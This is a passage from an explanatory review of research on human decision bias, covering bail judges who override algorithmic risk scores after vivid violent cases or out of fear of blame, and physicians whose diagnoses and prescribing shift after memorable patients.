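Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (SE 6.1) and 10 percent did better. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate (SE 0.5).

When the researchers counted only new violent arrests, 94 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a willingness to accept more missed hearings in order to prevent violence doesn't explain the result. The share was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and it was at least 74 percent in every group of defendants they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

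The researchers also report that 69 percent of judges did worse than someone picking defendants at random (SE 14.1). That share falls to 41 percent if they don't adjust for when the judges worked, falls to 20 percent if they count only missed hearings, and rises to 92 percent if they fit a more flexible line. The comparison with the algorithm barely changes in most of these checks, so the evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

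These results cover all overrides, including lenient ones, but the published averages also allow a rough check on harsh overrides alone. Among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and the judge did release, 14 percent had some misconduct. The estimate for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, including those the judge jailed, is 13.8 percent. Together, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of roughly 12 percent if released, about the same as the others. If judges had been acting on good private information, that rate should have been clearly higher. But if the 13.8 percent is off by one standard error, the 12 percent estimate changes by about 7 points.

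The comparison between strict and lenient judges supports the same conclusion. The misconduct rate among released defendants was practically unrelated to the judge's release rate. If harsh overrides mainly removed dangerous people, judges who detained more defendants should have had less misconduct among those they released.

The defendants who received harsh overrides had worse records than the low-risk defendants whom judges released. They had 13 prior arrests on average, compared with 7, and 52 percent were on probation or parole, compared with 18 percent. A pretrial officer had recommended an override for 31 percent of them, compared with 6 percent. The judges therefore had reasons for these detentions, but the features that worried them were at best weakly related to misconduct once the score was known.

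### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, but many judges had too few cases to tell which ones did. Angelova and colleagues therefore used a looser definition to compare better and worse judges. They labelled a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise, so a judge who was 80 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm counts as high-skill. On average, the misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's for the 43 low-skill judges and 1.5 points below it for the 19 high-skill judges.

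Judges' results partly reflect luck, but the differences between judges persisted. A judge who was predicted from her first half of cases to do one point worse than the algorithm did 0.69 points worse on average in the second half (SE 0.27). Experience, politics and a law degree didn't clearly predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group (SE 12).

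Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and they used the facts behind the score in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score. The score already accounts for probation or parole, so both groups may have been counting it twice.

To find out where the groups differed, Angelova and colleagues built a statistical model of each group's habits, using only the facts available to the algorithm. Judges who always followed these habits would have done slightly worse than the algorithm, by 0.2 points in the high-skill group and 0.7 in the low-skill group. High-skill judges did better when they departed from their habits, while low-skill judges did worse. The researchers conclude that the high-skill judges made good use of private information and the low-skill judges mostly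 added noise.

Some details in the reports support this. An out-of-state address, which the researchers say isn't particularly predictive of misconduct, lowered the chance of release by 9 percentage points with a low-skill judge and 3 with a high-skill one. High-skill judges put more weight on a violent charge involving an adult victim. However, adding the facts the researchers had coded from the reports to their model explained hardly any more of the gap between the groups. The judges had little besides the reports to go on, so the high-skill ones may have noticed something in the text that the coding missed.

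The better judges may also have prevented misconduct instead of predicting it. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision (SE 6), 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment (SE 3), and 10 points less likely to set money bail (SE 5). The comparison with the algorithm assumes that these conditions don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, judges who order them will seem to predict it better than they do.

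A survey gives further hints, though only 28 of the judges answered the relevant questions. Of the 11 high-skill judges, 8 gave above-median importance to a defendant's finances when deciding whether to set bail, compared with 6 of the 17 low-skill judges. For mental health, the numbers were 7 of 11 and 4 of 17. Angelova and colleagues also report that low-skill judges placed more weight on race, but this is based on 2 of the low-skill judges, compared with none of the high-skill judges.

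### The reaction to a violent arrest

The test for recall bias is an event study, which follows decisions just before and just after an event. Here the event is a hearing for someone arrested for homicide or another grave violent crime, such as rape or kidnapping, while on pretrial release. The judge at the hearing usually isn't the one who released that person, so the arrest isn't feedback on her own earlier decision. It also gives her very little information about the next defendant.

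For each of 51 judges, the researchers took the first such hearing in the data and tracked the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants over the four shifts before and after it. The comparison also included 9 judges who had no such hearing. The researchers adjusted for facts about the defendants, each judge's usual leniency, and the time and type of shift.

Over the four shifts after the hearing, the release rate fell by 5.4 points on average. It was lowest in the second shift and back to normal by the fourth. Among low-skill judges, the largest drop was about 12 points, according to the graph description in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the working paper it issued.

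| Group | Change in release rate, in points (SE) | Change in harsh overrides, in points (SE) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −5.4 (1.7) | +5.2 (1.8) |
| Low-skill judges | −5.6 (2.2) | +5.0 (2.4) |
| High-skill judges | +0.2 (2.2) | +0.5 (3.0) |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 (2.3) | +10.6 (2.7) |
| White defendants | −0.7 (2.4) | −0.2 (2.5) |
| Defendants on probation or parole | −9.4 (3.8) | +8.9 (5.4) |
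| Other defendants | −3.6 (1.2) | +4.5 (1.2) |

A run of unusually risky defendants doesn't explain the fall, because the release rate expected from everything the researchers coded from the reports changed by only 0.3 points. Release rates also weren't falling before the hearing. When the researchers compared the affected judges only with the 9 who never had such a hearing, the drop was 4.4 points (SE 2.2), which is similar in size but less certain.

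The true reaction may be somewhat larger. The researchers' baseline included all hearings from the same shift as the violent case. If a judge became harsher that afternoon, those decisions lowered the baseline and made the later drop look smaller.

### Which judges and which defendants

The evidence that high-skill judges are immune to vivid cases is weak. The gap between the two skill groups is 5.8 points. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is about 3.1 (the square root of 2.2² + 2.2²), so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Angelova and colleagues report a p-value of 0.064. If the groups reacted alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. For harsh overrides, the p-value is 0.246. The data are also compatible with a drop of about 4 points among high-skill judges.

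The difference by race is much clearer, with p-values of 0.007 for release and 0.003 for harsh overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest that non-white defendants better match judges' picture of someone who commits a violent crime while on release, so a recent case has more effect on how judges see them. They offer a similar explanation for defendants on probation or parole, a status judges already weigh too heavily.

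A simpler explanation works for probation. The averages in the working paper imply that judges normally detained about 28 percent of low-risk defendants on probation or parole, and about 7 percent of other low-risk defendants. Many people on probation were probably close to the threshold for detention, so a judge who became equally more cautious about everyone would raise their detention rate more than that of the others. The odds of a harsh override rose by about 50 percent for defendants on probation and 70 percent for the others. These figures are no evidence that judges became especially alarmed about people on probation, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.133 for release).

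By the same calculation, judges normally detained about 10 percent of low-risk white defendants and 13 percent of low-risk non-white defendants. After the violent case, the odds of a harsh override roughly doubled for non-white defendants and didn't change for white ones, a difference that general caution doesn't explain.

The split by race looks more like stereotyping than learning. A rational judge would also apply what she learned from an attack mainly to similar people, but race is a very poor measure of similarity when she already has a defendant's record and charges. The researchers divided defendants by race without considering the race of the person in the violent case, so the split doesn't show that judges reacted to a defendant's resemblance to that person. A sharper test would check whether judges reacted more strongly when the two were the same race.

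### Whether the judges overreacted

The event study provides good evidence that the hearing made judges harsher. It is harder to establish that they overreacted, but Angelova and colleagues give three reasons to think the judges did: the extra defendants detained were low-risk, misconduct among released defendants didn't change, and the reaction soon faded.

The evidence that the reaction was concentrated on low-risk defendants is the least persuasive. They account for most of the extra detentions, but they are also 84 percent of all defendants. If the 5.2-point rise in harsh overrides is a share of low-risk defendants, as the graph's description suggests, their chance of release fell about as much as the overall drop of 5.4 points. The drop among high-risk defendants would then have to be 6 or 7 points. These estimates are too imprecise to show which group was affected more.

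Even a reaction confined to low-risk defendants could be reasonable. The person in the violent case had been released, perhaps with a low score. If so, the arrest would be slight evidence that low scorers are more dangerous than the judge thought. If enough defendants were close to the judges' thresholds, a small change in belief could explain the whole rise in harsh overrides, from about 12 to 17 per 100 low-risk defendants.

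The misconduct result is too imprecise to show whether the judges became better at spotting dangerous people. If they had, misconduct among those they still released should have fallen. It fell by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 5.

This rules out little. Suppose a judge normally releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 percent of those released, or 12.8 people, have some misconduct. She now detains 5.4 of the people she would have released, a group with a misconduct rate of 30 percent. That prevents 1.6 cases of misconduct and leaves 11.2 among 74.6 released defendants, or 15.0 percent. The rate falls by only one percentage point, which is too small a change to detect in this study, even though the extra people she detained were much riskier than average.

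If judges had perfect foresight, so that every one of the extra 5.4 people they detained would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, the misconduct rate would fall from 16 to about 10 percent. With a standard error of 2.5, a study would find a statistically significant drop of that size only about two times in three. The unchanged misconduct rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the extra detentions were good decisions. The rate also counts every kind of misconduct, most of it much less serious than the crime that alarmed the judge.

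The fading of the effect is the best evidence that the judges had not learned something about risk. A judge who had learned something should relax only as she finds out that more and more of the people she released did no harm. In the study's data, the whole court held about 30 hearings a day. If that meant three shifts of about 10 hearings, a judge would have handled about 40 cases by the end of her fourth shift. Most of the people she had released would still be waiting for trial, so she would have little new evidence to justify going back to normal.

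This argument has limits. The exact timing of the recovery is uncertain because estimates for a single shift are less precise than the four-shift average. Shifts are also an uneven measure of time, since some judges work at the court full-time while others cover nights and weekends. Four shifts may take one judge less than a week and another a month or more, which would give the second judge longer to hear how her earlier releases turned out.

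Comparing judges by experience would provide another test. The records start only in 2016, so a veteran judge's first violent case in the data is unlikely to be the first of their career. A strong reaction among veterans would therefore point to vivid memories rather than learning. The working paper compares judges by skill, but skill was unrelated to experience, so that comparison can't replace one by experience.

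The fact that the effect fades is evidence against learning, but it doesn't prove that the judges' estimates of risk changed at all. A judge upset by a murder might temporarily regard violence as worse than before, and detain people she still thought unlikely to commit any. A temporary fear of blame would produce the same pattern. Public pressure can have short-lived effects on judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards.

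Researchers can't use court records to distinguish these three explanations, because the records contain the judges' decisions but not their estimates of risk. None would be a good legal reason for a harsh override in this city, because a stranger's arrest has almost no bearing on the defendant's risk of misconduct.

The measured reaction, whatever its cause, accounts for few of the city's harsh overrides. If each of the 51 judges heard about 10 cases per shift, an increase of 5.2 points over four shifts comes to roughly 90 extra harsh overrides, out of 3,784 in the study. The main analysis leaves out reactions to later violent cases, which would add to that number. But even if recall bias caused all 90, most harsh overrides must have had another cause, unless judges reacted as strongly to many later cases as they did to the first.

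## Judges who fear blame for a release that goes wrong

A judge can detain a low-risk defendant without overestimating the danger. If she releases him and he kills someone, reporters and political opponents may ask why he was free, but nobody will know if she detains a defendant who would have been harmless. A judge who worries about her reputation or her job therefore has a reason to detain people she believes are probably safe.

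Suppose a judge puts a defendant's chance of violence at 2 percent and thinks releasing someone who turns violent is 24 times as bad as a needless detention. Her threshold for detention is 4 percent, so she should release him. If the prospect of public blame makes such a release 60 times as bad for her, the threshold falls to about 1.6 percent and she detains him. Now suppose a new law recommends release, and she expects half of that extra blame to fall on the legislature. Such a release is now 42 times as bad for her, so her threshold rises to 2.3 percent and she releases him, though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

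### A recommendation without a new prediction

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Within a day of each booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge to describe the case and could also mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a 24-point checklist. Judges heard only the level, which was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). A pending case alone added seven points (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

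In June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail" (release without a money requirement) for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated the scores. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The legislature was asking for a big change, since 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been granting lenient bail in less than a third of them.

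Albright first compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, where judges got no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, or about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

A second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cutoff. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail more often just below the cutoff, by 6.5 percentage points, partly because they heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Albright attributes the increase of 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points,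 so this is a relative increase of roughly 40 percent.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been responding to a prediction they hadn't heard before. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges respond to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Correcting for the other 20 percent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail for marginal cases.

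Earlier versions of Albright's paper gave higher figures for marginal cases, with 50 percent in a March 2024 draft and 40 percent in the abstract of the 2024 Minneapolis Fed working paper. The latest range is also less certain than it looks. It reflects uncertainty about how strongly judges responded to the "high" label but not chance variation in the data, which include less than three months from before the law.

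The most persuasive result comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could tell from the phone call that they were low-risk, so the label should have added almost no information. Before the law took effect, judges still required money bail from about a third of them. Afterwards, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Whether the recommendation worked as cover

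Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In her model, the only harm judges can suffer is to their reputations. A judge gets no criticism if someone commits a crime after she set money bail, because she was visibly cautious. She gets a lot if she required no money, but less if the law had recommended that decision. In an interview with McKay, Albright said that some of the blame may pass to the legislature. She also cites reports that judges in New York routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to.

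This explanation fits the data, but Albright didn't measure blame or judges' fear of it, and other explanations fit too. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, though the reason could be very short.

The recommendation might also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. Judges heard the word "moderate" without a probability attached. If lawmakers then recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, a judge could reasonably infer that those defendants were less dangerous than she had thought. Albright rules this out in the model by assuming that a recommendation conveys nothing about risk beyond the label. The result for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors suggests that changed beliefs aren't the whole explanation, since judges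 had little to learn about these defendants.

If judges use a risk tool because it protects them from blame, their use should last as long as the law behind the tool does, unless they stop believing in that protection. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites an evaluation by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as official support declined. That looks more like a response to administrative pressure than to fear of blame, although judges may also feel less protected by a recommendation that officials no longer support.

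Evidence about the public's reactions is less favourable to Albright's explanation. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* reports two survey experiments using three representative American samples. They did not support the idea that people would blame a judge differently depending on whether she agreed with the algorithm. Judges could still believe that a recommendation protects them, and their decisions depend on what they believe. They may also worry less about the average citizen than about a newspaper or a rival candidate. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

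### What judges say about scores and newspapers

Esthappan asked 27 judges how they used risk scores. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban U.S. courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. The video interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

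Judges relied on scores most when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, described running into court without having read the file and turning straight to the page with the number. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores useful but got little from those in the middle. Judge Miller advised listening to the tool when the judge was going to release the person anyway. He thought the tool was more accurate than a judge's gut feeling, but someone who follows his advice will pay most attention to scores that agree with a decision already made, which is consistent with confirmation bias.

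These judges set aside both high and low scores. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. She also distrusted low scores in cases with victims or weapons, which the tool in her court didn't count. Esthappan later watched her hear the case of a man who had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. His lawyer argued for release because his score was low, and Garcia interrupted to order detention.

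It's hard to say why Garcia did that. The tool didn't account for the gun, which may be good evidence of danger. She may also have thought that a shooting with such a weapon would be so bad that even a small risk was too much, or worried about the news coverage. Judges who override a low score because of the charge itself have a weaker justification, because all four tools already include current charges and these judges may be counting the same fact twice.

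Several judges talked openly about publicity. Judges in the Southern court had a "local newspaper rule", which one of them explained as not wanting to be in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Judge Jones said the worst nightmare was setting a lower bond for someone who then hurt somebody. There appeared to be no similar way to hold judges accountable for detaining harmless people.

The best evidence that judges use scores to protect themselves from blame comes from Judge Hall, who admitted that judges sometimes justify a release the victim opposes by telling the victim that the statute and the score guide their decision. In court, however, Esthappan heard judges habitually say "despite the risk score" before departing from it. Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. The examples suggest that they also used scores selectively to support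 leniency, since Hall used a low score to defend a lenient decision and Garcia rejected a high one as too harsh.

Public criticism doesn't always push judges towards detention. Judge Anderson complained of people who might shout on a judge's front lawn or call the judge a racist on social media. A judge could easily be accused of racism after a harsh decision.

These interviews show which reasons judges are aware of and willing to give, but a judge may decide on instinct and find the reason afterwards. Hall's admission is fairly credible because it is a little embarrassing, but Esthappan didn't measure how often judges did what they described or whether doing so changed who went to jail.

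Interviews are also likely to miss recall bias. A judge who fears newspaper coverage knows it, but a judge who remembers a vivid attack simply thinks the defendant is dangerous and will probably say so. Even if both influences were equally strong, an interviewer would hear more about the fear of coverage. Sometimes the two are impossible to separate. Judge Jones recalled seeing stories about releases gone wrong and thinking that it could have been any of the judges. The stories may have made such crimes seem more likely, the blame more frightening, or both.

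### Judges who use the same tool differently

If fear of blame were the main reason for harsh overrides, we might expect judges in similar political positions to treat low scores similarly. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found large differences among judges in Virginia, where the state legislature elects them for eight-year terms. The state uses a risk tool at sentencing to identify drug and property offenders who could safely receive an alternative to prison. In fiscal year 2016, 3,396 offenders scored as low-risk and so qualified for an alternative sentence, but only 42 percent got one. The rate for individual judges ranged from 7 to 85 percent.

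Some of that range may come from judges who had few cases, but the rate also varied from 22 to 67 percent across Virginia's 31 judicial circuits, which each handle more cases than a single judge. An alternative sentence wasn't always lenient, since nearly half of the low-risk offenders who received one went to a local jail instead of a state prison.

Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit court judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought sentences for these offenders should take account of their risk of reoffending. Only about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and one wrote, "I also don't go to psychics." Training consisted of two slides in a presentation for new judges.

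Seven in ten judges rated local alternatives such as drug treatment as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more alternatives would change how they sentenced. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health appointment. Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternative sentences without jail in districts with more treatment available. A judge who neither fears blame nor overestimates the risk might still send a low-risk offender to prison if the county has no treatment places.

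Administrative problems can even make a tool irrelevant. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool. After years of public objections, the state had reduced what the judge saw to a box marked either "Additional Information" or "NA". Pruss attributes the judges' indifference to changes like this, county customs about pre-sentence reports, and poor communication with judges. Judges who hardly notice a tool may depart from its advice without having considered it.

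The Virginia and Pennsylvania studies concern sentencing, where the judge is also punishing a crime, so their results may not carry over to bail. But they show that low compliance with a tool is poor evidence of either fear or bias.

### Telling fear of blame from recall bias

The most direct way to separate judges' fear of blame from their view of how dangerous a defendant is would be to ask them for the probability that a release will go wrong, as well as for a decision. Without that estimate, researchers can change something that should affect only the blame a judge expects, or only how dangerous the defendant seems to her.

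A recommendation with no new prediction is one such change, because it can spread blame but has no obvious effect on which crimes come to mind. Albright's result therefore supports fear of blame over recall bias as an explanation for some of the money bail that Kentucky judges had been setting, though it doesn't rule out recall bias. Fear of blame also doesn't fully explain how judges responded to the recommendation. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Fear of blame would explain this only if judges expect more criticism when a Black defendant reoffends. Stereotypes about who is dangerous could produce the same pattern.

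Elections offer another test, because a judge who fears blame should become harsher as a vote approaches and relax once it is over or if she doesn't plan to run again. Recall bias wouldn't explain this pattern unless the campaign filled the news with crime stories. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2024 study of re-election, mentioned earlier, found that judges became harsher as a vote approached, but with high-risk defendants, so it doesn't show that elections cause harsh overrides of low scores. The result may even fit the idea that scores give judges cover, since a low score would help a judge defend a release and a high score would make the release harder to defend.

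In two of the four courts in Esthappan's interviews, the Southern and Western ones, judges stood for re-election. But concern about the political legitimacy of scores seemed greater in the other two, where bail reform had become a public controversy. With so few courts, this is only weak evidence that publicity can matter without an election.

Publicity is harder to use to distinguish fear of blame from recall bias because it also makes a crime more memorable. Either could explain why judges become harsher after a widely reported attack. A better test would give judges the same account of an attack and vary whether the public will learn their names. Fear of blame predicts more detentions when judges will be named, while recall bias predicts no difference. Another test would keep the decisions anonymous and vary how vividly the attack is described, which should still affect judges with recall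 bias. None of the studies in this section makes either comparison.

A judge who released someone who went on to commit a crime may react strongly because she fears more criticism in the press, because she remembers the case better, or because she has learned something about her own judgement. Other judges' reactions are more informative, since those judges are less likely to be blamed for the release. In the event study of violent arrests, the judges who became harsher usually hadn't made the earlier release, which favours recall bias over fear of blame for a past decision. Albright points out, however, that a shocking crime may increase public scrutiny of every lenient judge. To rule that out, researchers would need violent cases that judges heard about and the public didn't.

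## Physicians who have just seen a memorable case

Recall bias is easier to isolate in medicine than in court. An experimenter can write a case with a definite correct diagnosis, show some physicians a similar-looking patient first, and count how many more mistakes they make than the others. Researchers can also use hospital records to track what physicians do after one of their own patients has a bad outcome.

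### Producing the bias on purpose

In an experiment published in 2010, Sílvia Mamede and others had physicians read about one disease and then diagnose different diseases that resemble it. Reading about the first disease led them to make more mistakes. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues repeated the procedure with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals and added training that might prevent these mistakes.

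The experimenters first gave the residents two hours of training, randomly assigning each to study either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. For each written case, residents gave a diagnosis, listed the findings for and against it and the main alternative diagnoses, and picked out the findings that point to only one disease. They then compared their answers with tables that four experts had filled in.

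A week later, the residents read five cases with a diagnosis attached and estimated how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. Four of the cases served to disguise the purpose. The fifth was inflammatory bowel disease for some residents and viral hepatitis for others, again at random. Immediately afterwards, everyone diagnosed the same six new cases in what the experimenters presented as a separate study. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but all six patients had something else. Two specialists who didn't know which group a resident was in gave each answer 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

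Reading about one patient with hepatitis gives a resident no good reason to expect hepatitis in an unrelated test. If residents wrongly diagnose it more often afterwards, they are making an error rather than applying something they learned. The table shows the average score per case.

| | After a look-alike case | Without a look-alike case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on those diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
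| Not trained on those diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Mamede and colleagues conclude that the look-alike case hurt only residents without the relevant training. Their main evidence is that these residents scored 0.24 on cases resembling what they had just read and 0.41 on the others (p = 0.005). But every resident had trained on one of the two sets of diseases, so these residents had trained on the diseases in the other cases. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the look-alike case and the training.

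It is fairer to compare scores within one row of the table. Without training, the look-alike case lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.24. This difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.06, by a rough calculation from the published results, so it is borderline statistically significant. Across all residents, the average score was 0.32 after a look-alike case and 0.39 without one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The trial therefore supports the 2010 result less strongly than its summary suggests.

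Residents with the relevant training clearly did better after a look-alike case, scoring 0.16 higher than those without it (p = 0.004). To "immunise" physicians, however, the training would have to help more after a look-alike case than at other times. It raised scores by 0.16 after a look-alike case and by 0.05 otherwise, but the difference between those gains could also be chance. The paper's comparison of the two groups' overall scores, which amounts to a test of this difference, gave p = 0.17.

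Mamede and colleagues argue that physicians are susceptible to this bias mainly because they lack knowledge, not because they reason badly. The wrong answers fit a slightly different account, in which the bias needs both a memorable case and a gap in knowledge. Residents without the relevant training named the look-alike disease in 0.60 of their three cases, on average, if they had just read about it, compared with 0.36 if they hadn't. For residents with the training, the figures were 0.30 and 0.25. Missing knowledge alone produced some of these errors, and the recent case seems to have added more among residents who couldn't tell the diseases apart.

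According to Mamede and colleagues, courses that teach physicians about biases have made them more aware of the problem but have largely failed to reduce their errors. Prompting physicians to reconsider a diagnosis while they work on it has been more successful. Training on specific diseases may be a third option, although the trial tested only residents, one week after the training, on difficult written cases.

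Similar training seems less likely to help a judge, because no fact in a court file can settle whether a defendant will commit a crime the way a single finding can sometimes settle whether a patient has hepatitis.

### Prescribing warfarin after a patient bleeds

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, lowers that risk but can cause severe bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) examined whether physicians in Ontario prescribed less warfarin after one of their patients had a major bleed while taking it.

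They found 530 physicians who had such a patient and who also treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after the bleed. For each physician, they compared the last of these other patients treated before the bleed with the first treated after it. The share who received warfarin fell from 48.5 to 41.9 percent. They then repeated the comparison with patients from later periods, and for physicians whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin.

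The table shows the odds of receiving warfarin after the event, divided by the odds before it. A figure below 1 means physicians prescribed warfarin less often after the event. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which contain the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
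| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

The physicians' prescribing of ACE inhibitors, another kind of heart drug, didn't change after either event. That makes it less likely that they had become warier of drugs in general or had started seeing a different mix of patients.

A physician can learn from a bleed, but if she is experienced, one case should raise her estimate of the risk only slightly. She may also discover a real problem, such as her clinic not monitoring doses carefully enough. But Choudhry and colleagues report that more than 91 percent of the patients were at high risk of stroke according to clinical guidelines, so for most of them a slightly higher risk of bleeding shouldn't have changed the decision. The reduction at 91 to 180 days was equivalent to about 12 fewer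 prescriptions per 100 patients, which is a large response to one case.

The effect was still present nearly a year later, whereas bail judges were back to normal by the fourth shift after a violent case. It appears to grow after the first 90 days, perhaps because some physicians didn't hear about the bleed immediately, though the ranges overlap. One would expect a lasting effect if physicians were learning, but also if a physician never forgets a patient her own prescription harmed.

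Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in physicians' warfarin prescribing after a patient who wasn't taking it had a stroke. A physician who was learning from her cases should have prescribed more. The researchers suggest that physicians feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they fail to prevent. Such regret would change how bad a bleed seems to the physician, not how likely she thinks it is, so it isn't recall bias.

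The contrast between bleeds and strokes is less certain than it looks. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent increase in the odds of prescribing, and would often have missed a smaller one. In the last two periods the estimated increase was 22 to 23 percent, so physicians may have reacted to strokes too, but later and less strongly than to bleeds.

### Changing the method of delivery

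Manasvini Singh studied more than 86,000 births over 21 years at two academic hospitals for a paper published in *Science* in 2021. After a complication in a vaginal delivery, physicians were more likely to perform a caesarean on their next patient, and after a complicated caesarean they were more likely to choose a vaginal delivery. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh gives the example of a haemorrhage during a vaginal birth making a caesarean more likely for the next patient, even if she doesn't need one.

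After a complicated caesarean, physicians were slightly more likely, by 3.4 percent, to switch to vaginal delivery for their next patient. In *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section*, Singh told Quartz that the last patient's outcome is one factor among many but shouldn't play any role.

In *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on the study, Li and Colby (2021) explain that switching after trouble with one patient would make sense if the next patient were very similar. But patients who give birth consecutively with the same physician usually have little in common.

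Two further findings make learning an unlikely explanation. First, only the most recent delivery mattered. Complications two, three or four patients earlier had no effect, although a physician who was learning about the risks of vaginal delivery would give those cases about as much weight as the latest one. Second, more experienced physicians switched more, but if physicians were learning, the experienced ones would switch less.

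The effect was slightly larger when the two deliveries were within 20 hours of each other and disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart. Few physicians would get good evidence in three days that their original view had been right, so this pattern looks more like a fading memory or emotion.

A stressful shift could in principle cause both a complication and an unusual decision afterwards. Li and Colby report that the result held when Singh accounted for fatigue, the number of patients and scheduled caesareans. To explain the result, a stressful shift would also have to lead physicians to choose more caesareans after one kind of complication and fewer after the other, which seems unlikely.

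Singh (2021) found small increases in bad outcomes, including deaths of mothers or babies, when physicians switched delivery methods after a complication. The study of bail judges, by contrast, was too imprecise to show whether the extra detentions were mistakes. Singh acknowledges, however, that one usually can't know how the same patients would have fared under the other decision.

If the switching was a mistake, recall bias may not be the only cause. Li and Colby suggest that confirmation bias may also contribute. A physician who is nervous about vaginal delivery after a bad experience may order tests or look for symptoms that would justify a caesarean. The patient's file would then contain apparently good reasons for a caesarean, and a researcher who took the file at face value would conclude that the patient's condition had prompted the switch.

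### Testing for a clot in the lung

Some cases are memorable even when nothing went wrong with the treatment. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, followed 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 American hospitals for military veterans. Across 416,720 visits, Ly tracked how often physicians tested breathless patients for pulmonary embolism after another of their patients was diagnosed with it. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lung that can kill and is hard to distinguish from other causes of breathlessness.

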